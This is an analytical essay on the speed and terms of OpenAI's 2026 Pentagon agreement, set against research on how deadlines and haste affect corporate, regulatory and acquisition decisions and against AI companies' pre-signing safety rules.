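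The talks were probably so short mainly because OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's central demand. Anthropic had been arguing about "all lawful uses" since the previous autumn. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and sought protection through technical controls and references to existing law. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, that the restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new legal standards. The blogger thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, asked how anyone could negotiate such a deal in two days, and concluded that OpenAI seemed to regard everything beyond its red lines as already illegal, which would have left little to negotiate.

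OpenAI would object that it won a concession Anthropic never had, but outsiders cannot confirm what the Pentagon conceded. Altman told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own safeguards and would not force it to make a model do a task the model had refused. The Pentagon had recently wanted the opposite. The draft or contract that The Intercept obtained, an early 2026 expansion of the 2025 agreement, contained a disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates". It defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that seldom refuse, and required OpenAI to test and refine them. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

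### What the first terms left open

The extracts that OpenAI published on Saturday barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention information that the government buys. Data brokers sell location records, browsing histories and financial details, and Axios explained that the original wording might have left the Pentagon free to analyse all of these. AI makes this gap more serious because, as experts quoted by Fortune (2026) have long warned, a model can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life, and do so for a whole population.

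OpenAI had reason to expect this problem, because it was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On Friday afternoon, hours before he finalised OpenAI's deal, Michael was asking Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Anthropic refused, insisting on a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such data. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI's negotiators knew on Friday. On Saturday Mulligan said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she added that the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance (Jeremy Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Fortune, 2026).

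The limits on autonomous weapons were also open to argument. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device itself, so a contract restricted to the cloud rules such weapons out. The Decoder, citing The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it. A drone can connect to a distant data centre over a network, so a model on a server in Virginia could still make decisions on a battlefield. OpenAI also promised that its models would not "direct" autonomous weapons. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, thought this still allowed a model to be part of such a weapon as long as something else made the final decision.

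Lawyers disagreed about how long the limits would last. Mulligan argued that by naming the relevant laws and policies in the contract, OpenAI had protected itself against later changes to them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replied that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time, and that the published wording did not oblige it to keep its current policy on autonomous weapons. He thought the surveillance terms were firmer, because they seemed to tie the Pentagon to existing interpretations of the law. He also said that nobody could judge the limits properly from extracts. OpenAI responded that government rules barred it from publishing a contract for a classified system.

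### The amendment

Objections came first from inside OpenAI, where many employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the restrictions "window dressing" on a contract that allowed any lawful use. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and the post drew nearly 500,000 views, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Customers reacted too. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reported that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent. Few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so even a rise that large can be a small share of users.

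Altman went back to Michael and asked to rework the contract. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including surveillance with commercially acquired personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. Mulligan named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

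Bullock called the new surveillance wording "a significant improvement" but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" leaves open what happens when analysts gather Americans' data while watching someone else. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies could also end without public notice, since Altman said that serving them would take only "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The new terms protect only "U.S. persons and nationals", which include citizens and permanent residents but not foreign visitors. Neither published version of the terms restricts foreign surveillance. According to Goldman, OpenAI's leaders had said at Friday's staff meeting that this was the most difficult part of the deal for them.

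A supplier renegotiated the text of a deal and got better terms within three days of a public commitment. That is unusual if corporate takeovers are any guide, since bidders seldom change their price after announcing a takeover. The terms of a deployment deal can therefore change after it is announced or even signed, and pressure from staff and customers can still have an effect at that stage.

Other companies probably could not repeat this easily, because OpenAI was in an unusually strong position that weekend. The Pentagon had just expelled the supplier of its main classified model and badly needed to keep the replacement. The amendment also helped the Pentagon, which was facing accusations that it wanted to spy on Americans. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". By May the Pentagon had agreements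 with eight companies and much less reason to make concessions to any one of them.

OpenAI might have obtained the better wording on Friday if it had waited. But the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a promise about commercial data that same afternoon, which suggests that the public reaction over the weekend changed the Pentagon's position. The two requests also differed. Anthropic wanted Claude kept away from such data altogether, while OpenAI obtained a ban on using the data for deliberate surveillance. The people involved mattered too, since the Times' sources said that Michael preferred dealing with Altman.

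It is not publicly known whether the parties ever signed the new wording as OpenAI published it. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms as of 1 May were the same as those of 28 February, and requested the full text of the contracts (Warren, 2026). The Intercept had similarly pointed out in March that outsiders could not check the promise on intelligence agencies without the contract.

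### Altman's explanation and his critics

Altman said on Saturday, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, that it "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". On Monday he told staff that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". His Monday admission was narrower than some headlines suggested. He regretted the timing of the announcement and how the deal looked, and wrote that such complex issues "demand clear communication", but he did not say that OpenAI should have refused the contract or that the wrong people had approved it.

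Altman's explanation for hurrying was that he wanted to calm a fight that he thought could damage the whole industry. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and Altman worried that the government might coerce or even nationalise an AI company. If the Pentagon had another supplier, it would have less need to force Anthropic to supply it. OpenAI's conduct partly fits this explanation. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic, and Altman publicly called the supply chain designation "a very bad decision".

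But a replacement also made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, so OpenAI may have strengthened the side that was escalating even if it sincerely wanted to de-escalate. When Friday's deadline arrived, Anthropic's executives believed they were a few words away from agreement and asked for more time. Michael already had a framework with OpenAI, and the Pentagon refused. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the other AI companies had "let the administration play them off against one another".

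Altman said that if the deal led to de-escalation, OpenAI would "look like geniuses", and if not, people would go on calling it "rushed and uncareful". By that test the deal has not done well. The Pentagon went through with the designation, Anthropic sued, and the case was still in the courts in September. The government might have gone further without OpenAI's deal, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act did disappear, but nobody has shown that the deal was the reason.

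Kalinowski objected to the lack of deliberation. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* quoted her as writing that AI had an important role in national security, but that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also expressed "deep respect" for Altman. OpenAI had announced the surveillance amendment five days before she resigned, so the better wording had evidently not resolved her complaint about how the company made the decision. OpenAI replied that the agreement created "a workable path" for national security work and made its red lines clear.

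De-escalation, even if it worked, would justify rushing only the parts of the deal that could help achieve it. OpenAI could have told the Pentagon and the public on Friday that the two sides had agreed in principle, then taken another week to settle the clauses. That might or might not have given the Pentagon enough assurance of a replacement. Altman has not publicly explained why the text had to be final that night.

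### Who was consulted

Altman's Thursday memo is the best evidence on consultation, but it describes only his plans. OpenAI's safety teams were to meet on Friday before the company decided. If they did, they had at most a day to review a framework that Altman and Michael had already drafted. No public account describes the meeting, who attended or whether anyone there could have stopped the deal. In the memo, Altman promised the safety teams consultation, as defined earlier, but did not mention sign-off.

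Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, supported the result. He joined Altman in answering questions on Saturday and argued that Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". Gao, who also works on alignment, took the opposite view. Their public disagreement doesn't show whether either had a say before Friday night.

At the staff meeting, OpenAI came closer to notifying employees than consulting them. Altman described a deal that was taking shape, and Mulligan and Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy, also spoke. Employees may have asked questions, but the final call was hours away, which left little time for their input to change the contract. At the following Tuesday's meeting, Altman told staff, "You don't get to weigh in on that", which Hvylya presents as a rebuke to employees who had raised concerns. Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* shows that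 he was talking about particular military operations, such as strikes on Iran, and saying that operational decisions belonged to Hegseth. He was not telling staff that they had no say in which contracts OpenAI signs.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's full board or its safety committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement before Altman concluded it. The four-person committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of new AI systems, according to Fortune (2025). Companies rarely publish what their boards discuss, so the lack of a public record does not prove that they were left out. But OpenAI spent a weekend defending the deal in public, and in the published accounts of that defence nobody cites a review by either body, which would have been an obvious reply to the charge of haste.

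Nolan reported that, after the amendment, some employees and outside analysts asked OpenAI to let independent lawyers read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. The request shows that most employees had seen little of the text.

### Other deals for comparison

The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 attracted far less attention. CDAO announced them together on 14 July, although the Pentagon had already disclosed OpenAI's award in June. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" in areas from logistics to intelligence. The documents that Biddle examined show that, beyond selling software, all four companies agreed to share information with the Pentagon, which would share information with them. The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of coming models. It is not known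 when the talks on any of these contracts began or how long they took.

The later classified agreements are only slightly better documented. Axios reported xAI's agreement on 23 February 2026, by which time xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard that Anthropic was resisting. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren complained that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about the terms. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released an AI model to the public.

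Axios reported that by 27 February the Pentagon had told Google and OpenAI that they would have to accept "all lawful purposes" to work on classified systems. OpenAI committed publicly that day, and Google's agreement was announced nine weeks later. Google may have examined the terms more carefully, or it may have agreed long before and waited while the Pentagon assembled a joint announcement. The Pentagon also needed Google less urgently once OpenAI had signed.

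For comparison, OpenAI announced far larger deals for its own computing supply in the autumn of 2025, as a customer or as a partner in developing chips. On 22 September it announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of computing systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. OpenAI announced agreements with the chipmaker AMD for 6 gigawatts on 6 October and with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom chips on 13 October. On 3 November, six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, OpenAI announced that it would buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years.

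Four such announcements came within six weeks, but their dates don't reliably show how quickly the deals were made. OpenAI and Broadcom said they had already been working together for 18 months. Some of the announcements also came before binding contracts. Nvidia's was a letter of intent and Broadcom's was a term sheet, and in November Nvidia warned investors that it might never reach a definitive agreement with OpenAI. By contrast, OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon on the day it was announced.

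| Deal | Earliest dated sign of talks | Public commitment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Unknown | 14 July 2025 (OpenAI's in June) | Unknown |
| xAI, Pentagon classified networks | Unknown | Reported 23 February 2026, announced 1 May | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Pentagon classified networks | Call on 25 February 2026, after earlier undated talks | 27 February 2026 | At least 2 days |
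| Google, Pentagon classified networks | By 27 February 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At least 9 weeks |
| OpenAI and Nvidia, computing | Unknown | 22 September 2025 (letter of intent) | Unknown |
| OpenAI and AMD, computing | Unknown | 6 October 2025 | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Broadcom, custom chips | About 18 months earlier | 13 October 2025 (term sheet) | About 18 months |
| OpenAI and Amazon, computing | Unknown | 3 November 2025 | Unknown |

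These cases are too few to average, and most lack a start date. They are also skewed toward deals that drew press attention. Reporters reconstructed OpenAI's February talks hour by hour because a rival was being blacklisted at the time and employees were angry enough to leak. A contract that a company reviewed quietly for eight months and then signed or rejected without a dispute would probably not be in the table.

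## What deadlines and haste do to decisions

Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its Pentagon deal, and the company announced better terms within days. But one deal can't show whether fast decisions are generally worse, and the best-known study of how companies make fast decisions suggests the opposite.

### The case for speed

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985, when the industry's technology and competition were changing quickly. The researchers interviewed the whole top team at each firm and traced one or two major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Four firms took six weeks to four months, and the other four took six to 18 months.

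The fast teams tracked orders, cash and engineering progress every day or week, so when a big decision came up they already knew most of what they needed and could decide quickly without looking at less information. The slow teams followed these figures less closely, and one spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

The fast teams also considered more options, and compared them side by side. When a firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a stock market listing. Its first-choice partner walked away, and it quickly closed a deal with its second choice. Most of the slow firms considered one option at a time and looked for another only after the first had failed. Eisenhardt suggests that executives who compare several options find each one easier to judge and become less attached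 to any of them.

At fast firms, the whole team tried to agree, and if it couldn't, the chief executive decided, often together with the executive responsible for that area. At a slow firm called Presidential, everyone had to agree, which one executive said "essentially gave everyone veto power". The team argued about a product for a year and reached a decision only after several opponents had left. A company that wants procedural checks on its deals therefore has to choose who can block them, because if everyone can, good deals will be stopped along with bad ones.

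The hasty choices in this study came from firms that were slow to decide. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a single product idea for almost a year. His team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, and he then picked a different product without consulting anyone, though nobody had seriously analysed it. At Omicron, the board was pressing the chief executive to name a strategy. He stopped the meetings in which his team had been trying to agree on one and chose an idea he had never discussed inside the firm.

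The fast firms did better afterwards. Two of the four were already growing strongly, the other two improved, and one of the slow firms went bankrupt within a year. Eisenhardt called this evidence "tenuous", since many other things affect a firm's results, and warned that an impulsive chief executive who decided fast in a different way might make fatal errors. Even the fastest decision in the study took six weeks. The study gives good reason not to let a decision drag on, but it doesn't show that a company can safely settle a contract in a few days.

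Larger studies partly support Eisenhardt. Judge and Miller (1991) found that companies in every setting they examined decided faster when they considered many alternatives at once, but that fast deciders performed better only in fast-changing industries. Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, gathered data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that firms whose leaders decided faster later had higher growth and profits.

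In *Fast or Slow?*, Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025) pooled 127 studies of speed in companies and put the average effect of decision speed on performance at a modest 0.21. If that figure is a correlation, as is usual in this kind of research, decision speed accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in performance (0.21² ≈ 0.04). The effect varied with the setting and the research method.

### Why these studies say little about deployment deals

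Part of the correlation may exist because success speeds up decisions. A firm that is doing well has money, confident managers and fewer quarrels, all of which make deciding easier. Baum and Wally reduced this problem by measuring performance after decision speed, but successful firms often stay successful for reasons unrelated to how fast they decide. Much of the research also relies on executives' accounts of decisions they made months or years before.

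The other difficulty is that most of these decisions could be corrected. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues surveyed 117 British firms about one recent strategic decision each (*Deciding Fast*, 2020). Nearly half of the decisions were about marketing, such as support for a new product. Only about a fifth were new business investments such as mergers, which are closer to a hard-to-reverse deployment deal.

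Shepherd and colleagues asked one executive at each firm how fast it had made a decision and another how well the decision had turned out, so that one person remembering it too favorably could not skew both answers. Across the whole sample, speed and quality had no statistically significant correlation. Speed helped more in fast-changing markets, but the results depended most on whether the firm's environment offered spare money and room to grow. Shepherd and colleagues suggest reversibility as the explanation, since a firm with plenty of resources can repair a bad decision, while a firm under threat may not survive one.

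AI companies fit the first half of this description well, since they have a lot of money and their market changes by the month. But money doesn't help much if the contract removes the right to suspend the service, or if the model runs on a network that the company can't reach. Even if a company is right to make most decisions quickly, it may need to take longer over a deal of that kind.

Some companies also create their own hurry. For *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) spent 19 months observing an Internet start-up. They concluded that a firm's earlier emphasis on speed can create the need for more fast decisions, a need that managers usually attribute to the market. According to Shepherd and colleagues, the start-up went bankrupt. They also cite research finding that new firms that decided fast were less likely to survive. *The speed trap* covers only one start-up, from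 the dot-com years when many failed, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Deciding fast and being hurried

All this research leaves open whether people decide well because they are quick, or are quick because the decision is easy. Chess offers a way to separate the two, because researchers can time every move and use a computer to judge its quality. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) applies this method to professional tournaments. An earlier version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), describes the data as more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games between players of roughly grandmaster strength. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, because professionals memorise openings, and compared every later move with the best one a chess program could find.

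Players chose better moves when they moved faster, even after the researchers accounted for how complicated the position was, how close the best two moves were and how much time the player had left. Yet players who were short of time chose worse moves. In the 2022 version, this effect appeared only when the researchers compared moves that had taken equally long.

A simple account of how people decide explains both results. Someone weighing two options collects evidence until it points clearly enough one way. If one option is plainly better, this takes little time and the choice is usually right. If the options are close or hard to judge, the person takes longer and still makes more mistakes. A long decision is therefore often a sign of a hard problem. Someone who has to stop early must decide the same hard problem with less evidence than they would otherwise have collected.

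Both results matter for a company considering a deal. More time may add little if everyone involved agrees within a day. But if the people who know the customer's intended use are still finding problems on the third day, the decision is hard, and a deadline does the most damage then. The comparison is limited because a chess player has nobody to consult and knows exactly what counts as winning. The researchers also may not have captured everything that makes a position hard for a human. They could not assign time pressure at random, and players who run short of time have usually spent it on earlier moves.

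### Deadlines fixed in advance

Evidence that deadlines themselves cause worse decisions is stronger when a law or contract sets the date long before anyone knows which decisions will fall close to it. The US federal budget is the largest example. Agencies generally lose money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week before it.

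Liebman and Mahoney explain in a longer summary that they also had quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology (IT) spending, so they could check what the money had bought. In the 2013 version of their paper, they reported that projects from the final week of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to rate below the central value. One agency had permission to carry unspent IT money into the next year. Its IT spending did not jump at the end of the year, and its late projects were no worse than the rest.

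That agency makes the study more convincing than a plain comparison of early and late contracts, but it is only one agency and may have differed from the others in ways that affected its IT work. The ratings are also a weakness, because they depend partly on the judgement of officials at the agencies that bought the projects.

Liebman and Mahoney argue that agencies hold money back in case something urgent comes up. If nothing does, they spend it at the end of the year on projects they had ranked low all along. An official could examine such a project carefully and still approve it, because the agency would otherwise lose the money. So their study also does not show that officials bought badly because they had too little time to think.

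Special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs, are a sharper example of the same problem. A SPAC has no business of its own. Its founders, known as sponsors, raise money on the stock market and then usually have two years to merge with a private company. If they don't find one, the investors get their money back. The sponsors typically receive a stake of about 20 percent if a merger goes through and nothing if it doesn't.

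*Perverse incentives of special purpose acquisition companies* (Dimitrova, 2017) examined 73 SPAC acquisitions. Over the four years after going public, the SPACs lost 51.9 percent on average, while other companies that listed in the same years gained 8.5 percent. Most of that gap has to do with SPACs in general rather than with deadlines, but acquisitions announced close to the two-year limit did worse than the others. Deals also did worse when the banks that had sold the shares would get part of their fee only if a merger took place, which suggests that advisers also respond to such incentives.

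The sample was small, and most of the deals took place around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. But *Clauses with Claws* (Leal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 1,231 SPACs and 625 mergers from 2009 to 2024. When a SPAC announced a merger near its deadline, its shares did 4 to 8 percent worse around the announcement than those of SPACs that merged earlier. In both studies, the late SPACs may have had weaker sponsors, who would have found poor targets at any time.

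### How a deadline lowers the bar

A deadline can have this effect even if nobody panics. Suppose a sponsor sees possible targets one at a time and can't go back to one it has refused. Each target's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The sponsor earns an amount proportional to the quality of the target it accepts, or nothing if it accepts none.

At the last target the sponsor accepts anything, because even a quality of 5 is worth more to it than nothing. One step earlier, it knows that refusing will bring it 50 on average, so it accepts only targets above 50. Half of the time it will find one, with an average quality of 75, and otherwise it moves on and expects 50. With two targets still to come, refusing is therefore worth

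0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5,

and the sponsor refuses anything below that. The table repeats the calculation for one more step.

| Targets still to come | Lowest quality the sponsor accepts | Average quality of an accepted target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.5 | 85 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 81 |
| 1 | 50 | 75 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

In this example, the sponsor understands every target perfectly but still abandons its standards at the end. When only one target is left, the sponsor will accept it whatever its quality. If a refund is worth as much to the investors as a merger of quality 60, they would have preferred their money back in six out of ten such cases.

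More time to study the last target would not change the sponsor's decision here, but a different payoff would. If the sponsor also had to buy a second stake, as large as its free one, at a price that assumed a quality of 60, it would lose money on any target below 30 and would rather let the company close. Some SPACs have a similar clause, which commits the sponsor in advance to buy shares when the merger completes. Leal and colleagues found that when a SPAC combined this clause with others that limited what investors could gain from a bad merger, late mergers did about as well as earlier ones, or better. Without protective clauses, the penalty for being late was about twice the average. The clauses made no clear difference to earlier mergers, which fits the example, because a sponsor with several targets still to come already refuses the worst ones.

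That result is tentative. Better sponsors may be more willing to accept strict clauses, no single clause had a statistically significant effect, and researchers who test many combinations will find some that look good by chance. Still, it suggests that part of the harm from deadlines comes from how people are paid, and that a company can address that part before any deadline exists.

At an AI company, the equivalent of the sponsor is anyone who gains when a deal is signed and loses little if it goes wrong. That could be a sales team with an annual target or an executive who wants to win a contract before a rival does. How AI companies pay the staff who sell to governments isn't publicly known.

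### Less time to examine

Before a merger, the buyer normally carries out due diligence, which means checking the target's accounts, contracts and legal risks. Daniel Wangerin (2019) used the length of this period as a measure of how thoroughly buyers checked. Buyers who took less time had weaker results after the acquisition and were more likely to write down its value.

The evidence on acquisitions is probably the nearest parallel to reviewing a deployment deal, but also the hardest to interpret. Competition from rivals may make a buyer both hurry and overpay. An overconfident chief executive may both skip the checks and choose bad targets. Elapsed time is also only a rough measure of care, as it is with deployment deals.

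The best-known evidence on how deadlines affect safety comes from medicines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has aimed to decide on most applications by set deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at any other time, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind.

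Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult applications might also take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, although some of the comparison drugs took even longer.

The FDA disputed the data, saying its own records did not support the result. The authors re-analysed corrected data and reported that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. A longer study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 again found more withdrawals and safety warnings among these drugs. They also looked at the FDA's advisory committees and suggested that deadlines do harm by reducing discussion late in a review. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but its direction was the same in each analysis.

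The SPAC explanation fits FDA reviewers less well because they do not earn a stake in the drugs they approve, though they were under pressure to meet the agency's targets. The suggestion about late discussion also matches what Eisenhardt saw at Alpha and Omicron, where the chief executives dropped consultation first as a deadline approached. In a deployment deal, the same pressure could shorten safety testing or exclude policy staff, while price negotiations continue as before.

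### When the customer sets the deadline

The deadlines in these studies came from budgets, statutes and founding documents. In a deployment deal, the other party often sets the deadline, as Hegseth did when he gave Anthropic until a Friday in February 2026. No comparable research exists on AI contracts, which are too few for a statistical study. But a deadline set by the other party differs from those in the studies in ways that should affect how a company treats it.

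A customer can set a deadline that suits it. It knows how many other suppliers it is talking to, and the AI company usually doesn't. In Eisenhardt's study, Zap could move quickly because it had several possible partners, and the Pentagon was in the same position when it talked to OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week. The side with more alternatives loses less if the deadline passes without a deal, so it can set a short one.

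A customer that supplies the draft may also gain when time is short. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, on how much people favour a preselected option. People favoured it more when they had little time to decide, and only slightly or not at all when they had longer. These were choices by individuals, and a company with lawyers should be harder to steer. Still, negotiators who have to finish by Friday will probably spend their time on the two or three clauses that worry them most and leave the rest as the customer wrote them.

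People in a hurry generally switch to simpler rules, such as picking the option that does best on the one thing they care about most. This is often sensible, because a simple rule can work better than a careful comparison they have no time to finish. The danger is that they miss something outside the few points they check. OpenAI's first published terms, for example, did not cover data that the government buys.

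A customer can also move its own deadline, which a SPAC sponsor or a budget officer usually can't, so the AI company should ask what would happen if the deadline passed. If a customs agency needs a system running before the summer travel season, the date reflects a real need. If the system still needs months of security clearance, as OpenAI's may have, the date has some other purpose, such as pressure, publicity or an expiring budget.

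Liebman and Mahoney's results imply that an AI company that sells to the US government will get unusually many urgent requests in September, and that the projects behind them will be worse than average. A supplier that accepts one gets paid, but it may also have tied its model to a use that the agency itself did not value highly.

A supplier can also make the opposite mistake and treat every deadline as a bluff. It will lose good deals that way, because some customers do leave and some carry out their threats, as Anthropic found. Companies that decide well under a real deadline have probably done most of the work before it arrives, as the fast firms in Eisenhardt's study had and OpenAI had in part.

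### Waiting periods

A waiting period prevents a commitment from taking effect until a set time has passed. For example, the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days before completing the deal. The wait gets longer if officials ask for more information.

The wait stops the companies from combining their businesses, which is the step that is hardest to undo, though they have usually already signed a merger agreement. It starts automatically, and neither side can waive it because the other is impatient. Officials who had no part in the negotiations use the time to examine the deal. Rival buyers face the same rule, so a company rarely loses a target by obeying it.

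Congress passed the law to protect competition, so it isn't the officials' job to judge whether a merger is wise for the buyer. The law shows that large, urgent deals can still go through after a compulsory wait, but it doesn't show that the wait helps companies make better decisions.

Consumer law more often provides a pause after signing than before it. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many purchases made at home or at a seller's temporary premises, where salespeople can apply pressure. But Jeff Sovern, a law professor, surveyed sellers who had to offer such cancellation rights and reported in 2014 that few customers ever cancelled.

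Most of those customers may have been happy with what they bought. Sellers may also behave better because they know a customer can back out, so the right could do some good even if nobody uses it. But to use it, a buyer has to notice the problem within three days, remember the right and take the trouble to cancel. If nobody acts, a doorstep sale stands, whereas a merger stays on hold.

An AI company that relied on a right to cancel after signing would face the same difficulty to a greater degree, because by then its chief executive may have announced the deal, the customer may have dismissed another supplier, and employees may have defended the contract in public. OpenAI amended its deal only after loud objections, and the amendment did not undo it.

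A pause between signature and go-live would be closer to the merger rule. Signing would assure the customer that it has a supplier and make it less likely that a rival will take the work. The contract would keep the model off the customer's systems for, say, 30 days and let the company leave without penalty if its tests for the intended use turn out badly. This could capture much of the option value of waiting. The drawback is that the customer would probably want a lower price or a matching right to leave in return.

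A pause helps only if someone uses it to learn more about the deal. Giving a SPAC sponsor six more months would also leave the sponsor with the same incentive to accept a weaker deal when the time ran out. Liebman and Mahoney found that year-end projects were as good as the others at the agency whose IT money did not expire. But the two economists acknowledged that agencies free to carry money over might put off decisions, according to Chicago Booth, the business school.

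A legal wait would also have the advantage of binding competitors, which a wait adopted by a single company would not. In November 2026, Amodei made the best-known recent proposal for a compulsory pause in AI, a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That rule would apply only to developing models, so a company could still sign a contract to supply an existing model to an army or a government without waiting.

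## What the companies' written rules require before signing

Few laws make an AI company wait before it signs a deployment deal, so most of the delay has to come from the company's own rules. The most detailed public ones are frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage the most severe risks from its models and who makes the decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) counted twelve companies with such a document.

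These frameworks mainly call for a review when a model becomes more capable. A company can often supply an already approved model to a new customer for a new purpose without triggering a review.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer's duties include reviewing "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

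Anthropic doesn't define a major contract by its value, customer or purpose, and it doesn't require the officer to finish the review before anyone signs. The officer approves decisions to deploy models but only reviews contracts, so on a plain reading an unfavourable review would not stop a deal. However, supplying a model to a large new partner is arguably also a decision to deploy it, and the officer's job includes interpreting the policy. An assertive officer could therefore insist on approving a contract. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether an officer has ever done so, or whether the officer reviewed the $200 million Pentagon award of July 2025.

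The review is also narrow, because the policy covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to documents such as the Usage Policy. Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons came from its usage rules, so an officer could probably find that a contract crossing both was consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Usage Policy covers these uses but doesn't specify who approves exceptions for government customers.

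Anthropic describes its approval process for models in much more detail. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report on how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk justified. The process has four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
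4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

The officer therefore comes close to having sign-off on models, although Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The board and the Trust are normally only notified. Under the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the Trust received this information before Anthropic went ahead with a deployment. The current version requires only that the Trust and the board receive it "promptly" after the approval.

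The board and the Trust must themselves approve a risk report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose so much. This extra check is sensible because every company in a race can make that argument. Executives can defend a deployment deal in much the same way, by saying that a rival will take the work if they refuse. But the check applies only to risk reports, so the policy doesn't require the board to approve a contract justified that way.

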